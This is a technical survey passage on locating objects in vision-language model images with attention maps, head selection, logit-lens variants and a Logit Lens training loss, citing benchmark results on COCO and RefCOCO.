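In their main text, Jiang and colleagues describe the LLaVA baseline as the attention values between generated tokens and the image, and don't mention selecting particular heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and averaging over many of them can hide the few that locate objects.

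Attention sinks make the average even worse. A head's weights have to add up to 1, even if nothing in the input is relevant to that head. Much of the weight then goes to a few tokens that attract attention whatever the prompt. If one of these tokens is in the image, it also raises the mean of the heatmap, so thresholding at the mean leaves out parts of the object.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bits, Not Boxes*, measured the effect with questions about objects in COCO photographs, such as whether the picture contains a frisbee. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the average attention peaked at the top-left image token for 89% of the questions. It peaked on the right object for 9.7% of the questions, whereas a randomly chosen token would have landed on it for 19.3%. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) reports that attention also spreads more widely as images become more visually complex.

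Fu and colleagues' remedy is to compare the attention under the question with the attention under a generic instruction to describe the image. For each head, they compute how each token's share of the head's image attention changes:

$$d_i = \log_2 P_i^{\text{question}} - \log_2 P_i^{\text{generic}}$$

A corner token that gets 40% of the attention under both prompts scores 0, while a token on the cat that rises from 1% to 4% scores 2. Average attention would give the corner token ten times the value of the cat token.

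The comparison works better in some layers than in others. To weight the layers without using labels, Fu and colleagues measure how much the question redistributes each head's attention within the image. They subtract the redistribution that the same two prompts cause on a plain gray image and average the result over 385 questions, although ten turned out to be enough.

The table shows their COCO results, averaged over six VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. Pointing accuracy is the share of questions for which the map's highest value lies on the object, and AUC measures how well the map ranks the object's tokens above the others. ViCrop is an earlier method that also compares two prompts. The version here uses one layer, chosen with labelled objects.

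| Map | Pointing accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.196 | 0.500 |
| Average attention | 0.221 | 0.670 |
| Chefer and colleagues, simpler version | 0.302 | 0.679 |
| *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* | 0.505 | 0.722 |
| ViCrop, layer chosen with labels | 0.731 | 0.815 |
| Fu and colleagues | 0.723 | 0.843 |

Average attention does little better than chance at pointing, but its AUC of 0.670 shows that it contains some information about the object's location. Masking the sinks raised its pointing accuracy by 0.13 to 0.50, depending on the model. Masking might also have improved the attention baseline in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, so decoding's advantage over attention is probably smaller than the 5.9 points reported.

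Fu and colleagues also tested rollout, Grad-CAM and a heatmap made from final-layer logits, a form of logit lens. Their own method had the best average scores of all the maps that require no labels. But they computed the logit map and the gradient-based maps for the first token of the model's answer, which put those maps at a disadvantage. For a question about whether there is a frisbee, that token is normally "yes". There is little reason to expect a logit map for "yes" to highlight the frisbee, so the test doesn't show how a heatmap for "frisbee" would have scored.

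### Selecting the heads that locate objects

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, found that three heads can be enough. They used 1,000 image-phrase pairs from the RefCOCO training set and looked at the attention from the last token of each phrase. They first discarded heads that give little of their total weight to the image, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B meant less than 24% on average.

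For the remaining heads, they calculated a spatial entropy. They marked the tokens with above-average attention and grouped adjacent marked tokens into connected regions. If $p_k$ is the share of the marked tokens in region $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

One compact region gives an entropy of 0, and four regions of equal size give 1.39. For each pair, Kang and colleagues recorded the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and they kept the three heads that appeared most often. This procedure doesn't use boxes or masks. The attention maps of higher-ranked heads tended to overlap better with the true objects, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model.

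The method locates an object by smoothing the three attention maps, adding them up, applying a threshold and drawing a box. On the RefCOCO validation set, LLaVA-1.5-7B found 86.5% of the objects, nearly as many as Shikra-7B (87.0%), a VLM trained to write box coordinates. The older CLIP-based method ReCLIP found 45.8%. LLaVA-1.5's training data include RefCOCO, which may have helped, but the first version of LLaVA found 80.3% without it.

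This task is harder than ImageNet-Segmentation because the phrase often refers to one of several similar objects. Unlike a logit lens heatmap, the attention map comes from a text position that has access to the whole phrase, so it can single out, for example, the cat on the left.

A few attention heads aren't always the best choice. Fu and colleagues used labels to pick three heads per model. On RefCOCO, these heads had a lower pointing accuracy than the group's own method (0.609 against 0.674) but a higher AUC (0.785 against 0.755). *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) looks for the part of an object that a person would use for an action, and reports that a single layer or head is often not enough for this.

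*Segmentation From Attention*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, selects whole layers. Hossain, Siam and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of One*, an earlier version of the paper, describe how it works. They compute an attention map for each class name and use a softmax over the classes to turn the maps into class probabilities at each patch. They then rate each layer with a measure called InfoScore:

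$$\text{InfoScore} = \frac{\text{entropy of the class shares over the whole dataset}}{\text{average entropy of the class shares within one image}}$$

A good layer should assign few classes within each image but many across the dataset. Suppose the dataset is two photographs, one of a cat and one of a bus. A layer that assigns 90% of each photograph to the right class has an entropy of 0.33 within each image and 0.69 overall, so its InfoScore is 2.1. A layer that assigns 90% of both photographs to "cat" scores 1, and so does a layer that splits every image evenly between the two classes.

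Hossain and colleagues tested this mainly on BLIP, an older VLM with separate layers for attention between text and image. On PASCAL VOC, counting the background as an extra class, the average of all 12 layers reached an mIoU of 42.8%. The two layers with the highest InfoScore reached 58.0%, and a randomly chosen layer reached 21.5%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best layer scored 41.8% and the best two together scored 40.7%.

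Much of this performance doesn't come from attention. Hossain and colleagues also asked LLaVA whether each class was in the picture and multiplied the class's map by the probability of "yes". Without this step, the score for the two best layers fell from 40.7% to 23.3%. The same multiplication would be easy to apply to a logit lens heatmap and might reduce false masks for absent objects.

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, selected heads for a different ability, namely attending to whatever the model is currently describing. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B comic strips with six panels and asked about each panel in turn. If $A_{k,k}$ is the total weight that a head gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, the head's score is

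$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

They kept the 100 highest-scoring heads out of 1,152. As the model described the strip, the attention of these heads moved from panel to panel along with the text. It also followed the model's description of an ordinary photograph, from an easel to a plant to a globe.

Gandikota and Bau tested the gaze heads by forcing them to attend to one chosen panel and checking whether the model's answer described it, rather than by scoring these maps against masks. The answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 14.6% for heads outside the set and 16.7% by chance. On COCO photographs, directing the gaze heads to an object's box made the model name that object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for other heads. They also ran the comics test on Kang and colleagues' selection of heads, which did better than chance but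 worse than the gaze heads.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B show how different the two abilities are. Kang and colleagues used its attention heads to locate 87.2% of the objects in the RefCOCO validation set, but Gandikota and Bau could redirect its answers to the chosen panel in only 39.0% of cases. Gandikota and Bau suggest that gaze heads may develop only when training also updates the image encoder, which LLaVA's training leaves frozen. Resolution may matter too, since LLaVA-1.5 has 24 columns of patches, or only four for each panel of a six-panel strip.

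A map from gaze heads also covers only part of the process of producing a description. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identified heads for several steps in that process. Of its 32 heads that read the region being described, 23 were in Gandikota and Bau's top 100. Only 3 of the 18 heads involved in selecting which item to read were in that top 100, about as many as expected by chance.

### Which map to use

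The 2023 patch decomposition is no longer the best choice for outlining a named object with CLIP, because methods that share information between similar patches, such as GEM, usually give better masks. On the 1,449 PASCAL VOC validation photographs, Hossain and colleagues list an mIoU of 64.1% for NACLIP, which makes neighbouring patches more consistent, and 60.2% for their own BLIP maps with several prompts per class. The patch decomposition scored 38.1% on PASCAL VOC in the *ConceptAttention* comparison, although the rules for making masks differed. The decomposition is still the right tool for finding which patches made CLIP's image vector more similar to a text.

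The *ConceptAttention* results suggest that an attention map from DINO may be enough when a picture has one main object and the word hardly matters.

In a VLM, the logit lens is the most direct way to see which words match each image token, including words that appear in neither the question nor the answer. Attention from a text position is more suitable for finding the particular object that a question refers to, provided that one selects the heads or compares two prompts. No published comparison covered here tests the logit lens for the object's own name against selected heads on the same images, so it is unclear which gives better masks for a simple word such as "cat". Attention may also highlight context that helps the model write its answer but isn't part of the object, which is a disadvantage for masks. *Robust Reasoning Segmentation for Open-World MLLMs without Catastrophic Forgetting*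 (2025) trains a small two-layer transformer to remove such regions.

Attention maps that compare two prompts are also useful for choosing a part of the image to enlarge. On V\*Bench, Fu and colleagues raised the average accuracy of five VLMs from 44.2% to 50.2% by giving them an enlarged crop along with the image, except for LLaVA-1.5, which received only the crop. Crops from average attention gave 44.7%. But on TextVQA, which has questions about text in photographs, crops from average attention raised accuracy from 56.4% to 63.2%, while crops from the two-prompt maps raised it to 62.3%. Since the better map differed between these benchmarks, it helps to test both on the intended task.

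Gradient-based maps are well suited to explaining a single output score, especially for a classifier without a text encoder. They require a backward pass, which takes more memory because the program has to keep the activations of the whole forward pass. Chefer and colleagues' method had higher mIoU and mAP than Grad-CAM on CLIP, DeiT and DINO, so it is the better default where the code supports the architecture. Segmentation scores don't measure whether any of these maps shows what caused an answer.

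## Finding out why a heatmap is weak and reading the patches another way

A logit lens heatmap can be useful on one model and nearly worthless on another. In the COCO test by Feucht and colleagues, the plain logit lens reached an mIoU of 0.223 on Qwen3-VL-2B but 0.161 on Qwen3-VL-8B, slightly below the score of the lens built from random attention heads.

Its mAP on the 8B model was higher than that of the random heads, though, so the heatmaps ranked the tokens better than the masks suggest. Feucht and colleagues saw something similar when they used a word's highest probability to decide whether a picture contained an object. In some layers, the plain logit lens ranked pictures with the object above pictures without it, but the differences in probability were so small that they would be barely visible in a plot.

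The first step is therefore to check whether the order of the tokens is wrong or only the scale. Plotting log probabilities or ranks is easy, and if the object then stands out, a better threshold may be enough. If it doesn't, printing the top few words in several layers, for some tokens on the object and for the brightest tokens elsewhere, often helps find the cause.

| What the tokens show | Likely cause |
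|---|---|
| Unrelated names and word pieces, mainly in early layers | The vectors don't yet match the output vocabulary |
| Commas, "a", "in", or a word that would come next in a phrase | The vector predicts a next word instead of describing the patch |
| Words for the whole scene at a few tokens over sky or a plain wall | Register tokens |
| Pieces such as "glo" or "jack" on the object | The vocabulary splits the name, or the patch matches a part of the object |
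| The right word on the wrong object | The query word isn't tied to one object |

### Early layers

Vectors from early layers often match the unembedding matrix poorly. At layer 0 of Molmo2-7B, a VLM that Feucht and colleagues also studied, tokens from a street scene decode to "licht", "Barnett" and "Addison". In the nine models that Krojer and colleagues trained, their AI judge found a fitting word for fewer than 25% of image tokens in the lower layers. In the late layers, the share rose to 60–80% for the models built on the language model OLMo-7B, but three of the nine never improved much.

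Leaving the early layers out of the maximum removes many accidental matches and requires no extra computation. It may also remove some good ones, since "hat" and "bowl" were readable from the earliest layers in the LLaVA-1.6 examples from *Encoded but Unused*.

Another option is the tuned lens, a 2023 method that trains a small linear correction for each layer so that the corrected vector decodes to nearly the same prediction as the final layer's. Krojer and colleagues trained these corrections on about 1.15 million image tokens in each of four models. The share of tokens with a fitting word rose from 7.1% to 8.9% in one model and fell in the other three, in the worst case from 34.3% to 25.2%. The results are probably poor because the correction is trained to match the final layer's prediction, which often doesn't describe the patch either.

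### Punctuation and next words

A language model's final vector at the word "couch" mostly encodes whatever is likely to come next, rather than "couch" itself. Image tokens sometimes behave the same way. In a picture containing text, Krojer and colleagues found a token whose vector resembled the word "couch" but which the logit lens decoded as "potato". A heatmap for "couch" could miss that token even though the word is written there.

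The commas and function words in late layers may have the same origin. *When Language Overwrites Vision* explains them differently, as a by-product of forcing image vectors to resemble text vectors. According to this paper, a few directions shared by all text come to dominate the image tokens and hide what is specific to the patch. To find these directions, its authors collect the vectors of many caption tokens and compute their principal components $k_1, k_2, \dots$, the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then remove the first few from each image token's vector $v$:

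$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \big((v - m)\cdot k_i\big)\, k_i$$

where $m$ is the average text vector. After this step, a patch that had decoded to a comma decoded to "bench", one that had decoded to "by" gave "refrigerator", and one that had decoded to "in" gave "man". Linear classifiers trained on the image tokens also recognized COCO's object categories better in every layer. Both results suggest that the object information had been there all along. But the paper shows the decoded words for only a handful of patches and doesn't score any heatmaps, so it's unclear how much a mask would improve.

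A simpler remedy is to limit the candidate words. *Revisit What You See* (2025) decoded 173,173 image tokens from 500 COCO photographs at the final layer. Only 2.03% had a correct object name or synonym as their top word, and 21.72% had one among their top 30. Restricting the vocabulary to groups of related words made the match with the picture much clearer.

In the earlier four-word example, "cat" got a probability of only 0.05 at image token C because "the" took most of the probability. With a softmax over only "cat", "dog" and "grass", "cat" gets 0.88 at both A and C, and 0.05 at B, the token on the lawn. The list has to include words for the background, because with only "cat" and "dog", the lawn would have to match one of the two, and "cat" would get 0.73 at B.

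### Register tokens

Some image tokens don't represent their own patch. Vision transformers tend to produce a few patch vectors that are far longer than the rest, mostly over uniform areas such as sky or a blank wall. These vectors, called register tokens, store information about the whole image, so one may decode to "cat" even though its patch shows only wallpaper. Feucht and colleagues suspect that register tokens contributed to the low COCO scores they report. In one of their pictures, a token that may be a register decodes to "outdoors".

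This does little harm when judging whether a cat is somewhere in the picture, because the highest probability can be right even if it occurs in the wrong place. When the goal is a mask, however, it adds bright spots in the background. Not every long vector causes such a spot. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) compared these outlier patches with the separate register tokens that some encoders are trained with. The trained registers were more closely related to high-level concepts, while the outlier patches were more often associated with texture and structure.

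A quick way to find the outliers is to measure the length of each patch vector at the end of the image encoder. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed cutoff on this length in OpenCLIP, an openly trained version of CLIP. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 model, the outliers first appear after the MLP of layer 6, and fewer than ten neurons seem to produce them.

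The same researchers move the outliers out of the image without retraining the encoder. They add one extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. For each responsible neuron, they copy its highest activation to the extra token and set its activation everywhere else to zero. The long vector then forms at the extra token, and the patches keep their own content. Setting the activations to zero without moving them removes information the model needs, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet dropped by about 20% when they tried it.

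On ImageNet-Segmentation, the extra token raised the mIoU of OpenCLIP's attention maps from 34.7% to 40.0% and their mAP from 79.2% to 82.1%, but pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. The original model's mIoU is less than half its accuracy, so these values must be defined differently from the other ImageNet-Segmentation scores above. For DINOv2, the mIoU rose by only 0.6 points.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues also repaired the image encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B. LLaVA's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the language model's attention no longer had bright spots at the outliers. They didn't make logit lens heatmaps, but those should improve too if outliers are what makes them weak.

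Decoding the same token in a different way probably can't replace this repair, because the token seems to have lost its local information. In another experiment, the researchers used pictures of objects with a misleading word written over them. When they moved the outliers onto the writing, the share of pictures in which the word misled CLIP fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing with a plain colour reduced it to 7.6%.

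### The verbalization lens

The remaining causes mostly concern how one reads an image token's vector, and Feucht and colleagues developed their verbalization lens to address this. The lens decodes only the part of the vector that certain attention heads would pass on when the model names something.

They found these heads with a reading task. They printed random English words on photographs, asked the model to transcribe them, and looked at the last position before the answer. There, they applied the logit lens to the output of each head separately. A head's score is the average probability it gives to the printed word:

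$$s(l,h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(W_O^{l,h} o_n^{l,h})\big)[w_n]$$

where $o_n^{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ for picture $n$, $W_O^{l,h}$ converts it to the size of the residual stream, and $w_n$ is the printed word. The photographs matter, because Qwen3-VL-2B read 89% of the words on photographs but only 7% on a white background.

The highest-scoring heads are mostly in late layers. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top 10% with their averages, the models could no longer do the task. Doing the same to an equal number of random heads from late layers hurt performance less.

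These heads are used for more than reading text. In Qwen3-VL-2B, two of them attended to a subtitle when the researchers asked the model for a transcription, and to a mouse when the researchers asked which animal was in the picture. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers kept the transcription prompt but forced the heads to attend to a bird's wing, and the model wrote "feathers".

Redirecting attention in this way requires a separate run for every patch. The lens approximates it with one matrix. If a head attended only to one token with vector $h$, it would write $W_O W_V h$, where $W_V$ is the matrix that extracts information from the token. Adding up these products over the selected heads $\mathcal{O}$ gives

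$$L = \sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal{O}} W_O^{l,h}\, W_V^{l,h}, \qquad p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(L\,h_i^l)\big)$$

The sum covers 45 of the 448 heads in Qwen3-VL-2B and 115 of the 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B. It can be applied to an image token at any layer, even though in the model itself a head in layer 25 never receives a vector from layer 0. At layer 0 of Molmo2-7B, the tokens of the street scene now decode to words such as "cloud", "grass" and "concrete".

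The table gives the COCO scores. As with the plain logit lens, the heatmaps use the highest probability over all layers.

| Model and score | Random heads | Plain logit lens | Verbalization lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mIoU | 0.157 | 0.223 | 0.249 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, mAP | 0.224 | 0.462 | 0.463 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mIoU | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mAP | 0.302 | 0.374 | 0.407 |

The gains are modest. On the 2B model, mAP barely changes, so mIoU probably rises because the probabilities are easier to compare between words and pictures, which makes a common threshold work better. On the 8B model, the ranking also improves, but the mIoU of 0.190 is still close to the score from marking every token.

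The lens helps more with deciding whether an object is present. For each category with a single-token name, Feucht and colleagues compared 512 pictures that contained the object with 512 that did not. The verbalization lens separated the two groups almost perfectly in nearly all layers, while the plain logit lens produced a clear gap in probability only in late layers. A matrix built from all attention heads had a weaker effect, so selecting the heads matters.

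It isn't clear why the plain logit lens works so much better on the smaller model. One difference is that Qwen3-VL-2B uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors into words, while the 8B model uses two. Image tokens enter the language model in place of word vectors, so a shared matrix might decode them better in early layers. Feucht and colleagues didn't test this.

### When the query word is the problem

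A heatmap can look wrong because the query word is too broad, as Feucht and colleagues' picture with two phones shows. With the verbalization lens at layer 15 of Qwen3-VL-2B, "phone" marked both phones, while the Chinese word 手机 marked only the mobile and 电话 only the landline. Someone who wanted the mobile would have found the map for "phone" imprecise, although it matched the query.

This is only one picture, but it suggests trying a more specific word, and in Qwen models a Chinese word, before concluding that the model has confused two objects. The top words in Qwen models are often Chinese, which can leave little probability for the English name.

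A better lens can also help when the word is unambiguous. The verbalization lens located the small orange mentioned earlier, while the plain logit lens gave lower values scattered over the picture.

### Attributes, comparisons and relations

Choosing a different word doesn't help when the question is which object a property belongs to. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person in a green jacket. A VLM wrongly answers "green" to a question about the person's hair. The logit lens finds "green" in the picture, so the answer appears correct, but the word's probability depends only on whether green is present, not on whether the hair is green.

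They measured this on HQH, a set of questions about pictures, grouped by the kind of mistake they tend to provoke. For each model answer, they took the highest logit lens probability as a measure of confidence and tested how well it separated correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows the average precision for Qwen2-VL-7B. The chance level varies with how many of the model's answers were correct.

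| Type of question | Chance | Logit lens | Probability of the written answer | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Text in the picture | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

On the first three types, the logit lens was within 0.02 of chance, as it was for a second model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL-7B. Its score of 0.830 for attributes is high mainly because 81% of the answers were correct to begin with.

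ContextualLens, Phukan and colleagues' own method, replaces the unembedding matrix with the answer's vectors. It averages the vectors of the answer's tokens at one layer and computes the cosine between this average and each image token's vector, possibly at another layer. The highest cosine is the confidence score. The answer's vectors also contain information from the question. If the question is about hair, the vector for "green" represents something like green hair, so it can match a green jacket less well than the word alone would.

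Choosing the layers requires some labelled answers. Phukan and colleagues used 250 questions of each type to choose the layers and another 250 to measure the scores. For InternLM, they also chose the layers without any questions of the type they were testing. Most scores changed by no more than 0.015, but the score for text in pictures fell from 0.772 to 0.744.

Counting remains a weakness. In a picture with three people, the confidence was 0.891 for the right answer, "3", and 0.892 for the wrong one, "2". No patch looks like a number, so the vector for "3" has little to match. The model's output probability for its answer is a better guide here.

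### Searching for a box with ContextualLens

To locate an answer, ContextualLens can produce a heatmap by computing the cosine at every layer and keeping the highest value for each image token. But Phukan and colleagues also search for a box directly, which avoids the threshold. For every rectangle $s$ on the token grid, they average the vectors of the image tokens inside it, and choose the rectangle whose average best matches the answer's average vector $\bar{a}$:

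$$s^* = \arg\max_s\; \cos\Big(\bar{a},\; \frac{1}{|P_s|}\sum_{j\in P_s} h_j\Big)$$

where $P_s$ is the set of tokens in the rectangle. A grid of 24 by 24 tokens has 90,000 possible rectangles, few enough to try them all.

A two-dimensional example shows how the search chooses a box. Suppose the answer's vector is (1, 0), and two neighbouring tokens on a street sign have the vectors (0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, −0.4). Each has a cosine of 0.91 with the answer, but their average, (0.9, 0), has a cosine of 1, so the box covers both. Adding a background token (0, 1) would lower the cosine to 0.87, so the box stops at the edge of the sign. If both tokens had the vector (0.9, 0.4), one would match as well as two, and nothing would make the box grow to cover the rest of the object.

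Phukan and colleagues tested the heatmaps and boxes on two sets of questions with marked evidence. TextVQA-X has 3,620 questions about text in pictures, and VizWiz-G has 1,131 questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs. They report the results only as precision-recall curves. On both sets and both models, the ContextualLens heatmap had better curves than a logit lens heatmap that averaged the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

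The boxes were often more precise than the heatmap could be at any threshold, but they missed more of the marked area, especially on VizWiz-G, where a small piece of an object can be enough to match an answer about its colour. The boxes are therefore more useful for pointing a reader to the evidence for an answer than as segmentation masks.

Unlike a logit lens heatmap, the result depends on the question. Phukan and colleagues asked one question about what the younger of two boys was holding and another about the older boy. The answer to both was "ball", but the five best-matching patches included the younger boy's hand only when the question was about him. The drawback is that the model has to process an answer first, and each new question requires new vectors.

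### LatentLens

When you don't know which word to look for, LatentLens, a method by Krojer and colleagues, can describe an image token by finding similar words in real sentences.

The researchers run about 3 million short descriptions of picture regions through the language model and store the vectors of their words at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary token per layer. They compute the cosine similarity between an image token's vector and every stored vector, and list the closest words with the descriptions they came from. For a patch on a church tower, one of the closest matches was "clocks" in "large tower with clocks". The program can also use the descriptions to join word fragments, such as "b", "elf" and "ry" into "belfry".

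The method compares each image token with stored word vectors from all eight layers, whatever layer the image token comes from. Image tokens that had just entered the language model were most similar to word vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, rather than to those at the input. Krojer and colleagues suggest that image tokens already contain context when they arrive, as word vectors do after several layers. If so, the logit lens fails on early image tokens partly because it compares them with the wrong vectors.

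With LatentLens, the AI judge found a fitting word for 68% of the image tokens on average, compared with 24% for the logit lens and 32% for comparing the tokens with the model's input word vectors. The LatentLens results varied a lot between models, from 86% on Molmo-7B-D to between 55% and 62% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and only about a third on Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B.

The judge, GPT-5, was given the five closest words and the picture with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours. Its judgments matched those of human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. But the test measured how well the words described the picture rather than how well they could segment it. One fitting word out of five was enough, and that word could name a visible thing, a related idea, or something elsewhere in the picture. A token on the sofa that produced "cat" could count as a success, even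 though it would be an error in a heatmap for "cat". Words for things elsewhere made up roughly 11% to 15% of the matches. The test also didn't check whether a word was less similar to the patches where it didn't belong.

One could make a heatmap for "cat" by taking each image token's highest cosine with any stored vector of "cat", but Krojer and colleagues don't report masks made this way. Even if a high percentage of the decoded words fit, such a heatmap might not have a good mIoU.

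Preparing the vectors took about 13 hours and 26 GB of storage per language model. A random 1% of them needed about 250 MB and did nearly as well in a test on three models, finding fitting words for 67% of tokens instead of 72%. Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of judge to compare LatentLens with their verbalization lens, which requires no stored sentences. The two did about equally well on three models, but the verbalization lens scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Their comparison used only one patch from each of 100 pictures.

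### An order for trying remedies

None of these papers compares all the remedies on the same pictures, so it makes sense to begin with the cheapest.

1. Check that the program applies the final normalization and puts the image tokens back in the right order, particularly if the model uses tiles or merges patches. A scrambled grid is easy to mistake for a weak heatmap.
2. Plot ranks or log probabilities, and use only the later layers.
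3. Try other words, including narrower names, plurals, parts of the object and, for Qwen models, Chinese.
4. Restrict the softmax to a list of plausible words that includes the background.
5. If a few background tokens stay bright for many different words, measure the lengths of the encoder's patch vectors and try moving the outliers to an extra token.
6. Change the readout. The verbalization lens suits a single object name, ContextualLens suits an answer about a property or a particular object, and LatentLens helps when the right word is unknown.
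7. If none of this works, retraining the model is an option, for example with the logit lens supervision that Esmaeilkhani and Latecki propose.

With so many options to try, some combination will look good on a few pictures by luck. The final choice, like the choice of a threshold, needs to be tested on pictures that weren't used to make it.

### What a weak heatmap does not prove

A model may still hold information about an object when its logit lens heatmap is weak. In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) trained three VLMs with LLaVA-1.5's recipe, each with a different image encoder. For every stage of each model, they trained a linear classifier to assign each image token to one of the 150 classes of ADE20K, a collection of fully labelled scenes. The classifiers' mIoU dropped when the connector converted the patch vectors, then recovered over the layers of the language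 model. With CLIP as the encoder, it ended up higher than before the connector. The classifiers extracted useful class information even from early layers, where the logit lens usually does badly.

If a linear classifier trained on some labelled patches finds the cat and the logit lens doesn't, the patches contain the information but the logit lens isn't reading it out, so another lens may be worth trying. The classifier needs masks for training, so its own output doesn't count as zero-shot.

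Some weak regions reflect weaker information. Wu and colleagues found that tokens near the start of the image sequence recovered less because the causal mask keeps them from drawing on the rest of the picture. Letting image tokens attend to each other in both directions removed the disadvantage. Errors can also spread between patches. In pictures where the classifier mistook part of a ceiling for sky, stopping the image tokens from attending to the supposed sky corrected the mistake in earlier layers. A heatmap for "sky" that covers a ceiling may therefore accurately reflect the vectors, in which case changing the lens would only hide the model's mistake.

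## Training a model so that its patches decode to the right words

When the logit lens works poorly on a model, another option is to train the model until the lens works. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki do this with photographs in which people have drawn boxes around objects. During fine-tuning, they add a second loss, the Logit Lens Loss. For a photograph of a cat, this loss raises the probability of "cat" at the image tokens inside the cat's box and lowers it everywhere else.

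### The loss and its gradient

Let $B$ be the set of image tokens inside the box, $\bar{B}$ the set of all the others, and $p_i(w)$ the probability that the logit lens gives word $w$ at token $i$ in the last layer. In cross-entropy form, the usual choice for training probabilities, the loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\log p_i(w)\; -\; \frac{1}{|\bar{B}|}\sum_{i\in \bar{B}}\log\big(1-p_i(w)\big)$$

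Each term is an average, so a small object counts as much as a large background. Suppose two tokens on a cat give "cat" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and one token on the sofa gives "cat" 0.2. The first term is 1.50, mostly because of the token at 0.1, and the second is 0.22.

Ordinary training on the answer text continues alongside, and the new loss has a weight of 0.5:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLL}}$$

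The gradient shows what this does to an image token. Leaving out the final normalization, a training step moves the vector of a token inside the box in the direction

$$\nabla_{h_i}\log p_i(w) = \big(1-p_i(w)\big)\big(u_w - \bar{u}_i\big)$$

where $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for the word and $\bar{u}_i$ is the average row of all other words, weighted by their current probabilities. The vector moves toward "cat" and away from whatever competes with it. In the earlier four-word example, "the" had 95% of the probability at token C, so the step there would mostly trade "the" for "cat". It would be about six times as strong as at token A, where "cat" already had 0.84. Outside the box, the direction reverses and the factor becomes $p_i(w)$, so a patch of lawn that doesn't match "cat" hardly moves.

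The same step also pushes the vector away from synonyms such as "kitten". *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, gives this as a reason to replace the loss.

By comparison, the indirect signal from next-token training is weak. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki show that the attention weights from text positions limit its strength. The signal is exactly zero for the last layer's image vectors, because no later layer takes them as input.

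### Results on RefCOCO and the effect of SAM

The table gives cIoU in percent on the validation sets of RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. cIoU is the pooled score that other papers call oIoU. RefCOCO+ excludes absolute location words such as "left", and RefCOCOg has longer descriptions.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, RefCOCO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCO+ | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCOg |
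|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 63.2 | 52.4 | 53.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 54.5 |
| With Logit Lens Loss | 67.8 | 71.2 | 63.1 | 65.9 |
| With Logit Lens Loss, masks from SAM | 75.4 | 80.1 | 72.6 | 74.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data adds at most 2 points, so most of the gain comes from the new loss.

For the last row, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki draw a box around the bright area of the heatmap and give the box to SAM, which outlines the object inside it. SAM's weights stay frozen and it never receives the phrase, so finding the right object still depends on the heatmap. SAM mainly corrects the outline, which the patch grid is too coarse to capture accurately.

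SAM helps the untrained model about as much as the trained one. In *Angular Supervision*, adding SAM2, a newer version, raises the untrained Qwen2.5-VL from 63.2% to 71.3% on RefCOCO, the same score the Logit Lens Loss reaches without SAM. Someone who only wants better masks could therefore get a similar improvement without fine-tuning, though combining SAM with fine-tuning gives more than either alone.

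In Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's own comparison, PSALM, a model with a trained mask predictor, scored 83.6%, above the 80.1%. Other models that train on masks have since passed 80.1% as well. *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists 82.3% for Qwen3-VL-Seg and 83.4% for its own 4-billion-parameter model. On RefCOCOg, Xiaomi's model leads by more, with 81.1% against 74.3%.

### Why do the untrained maps score so high?

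Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the untrained model's heatmaps as sparse and confusing, but the masks made from them have an IoU of 63.2%. IoU can't exceed precision or recall, so at least 63.2% of all the pixels in these masks must lie on the right object. The masks must also cover at least 63.2% of the objects' total area, and a sparse map would normally cover much less.

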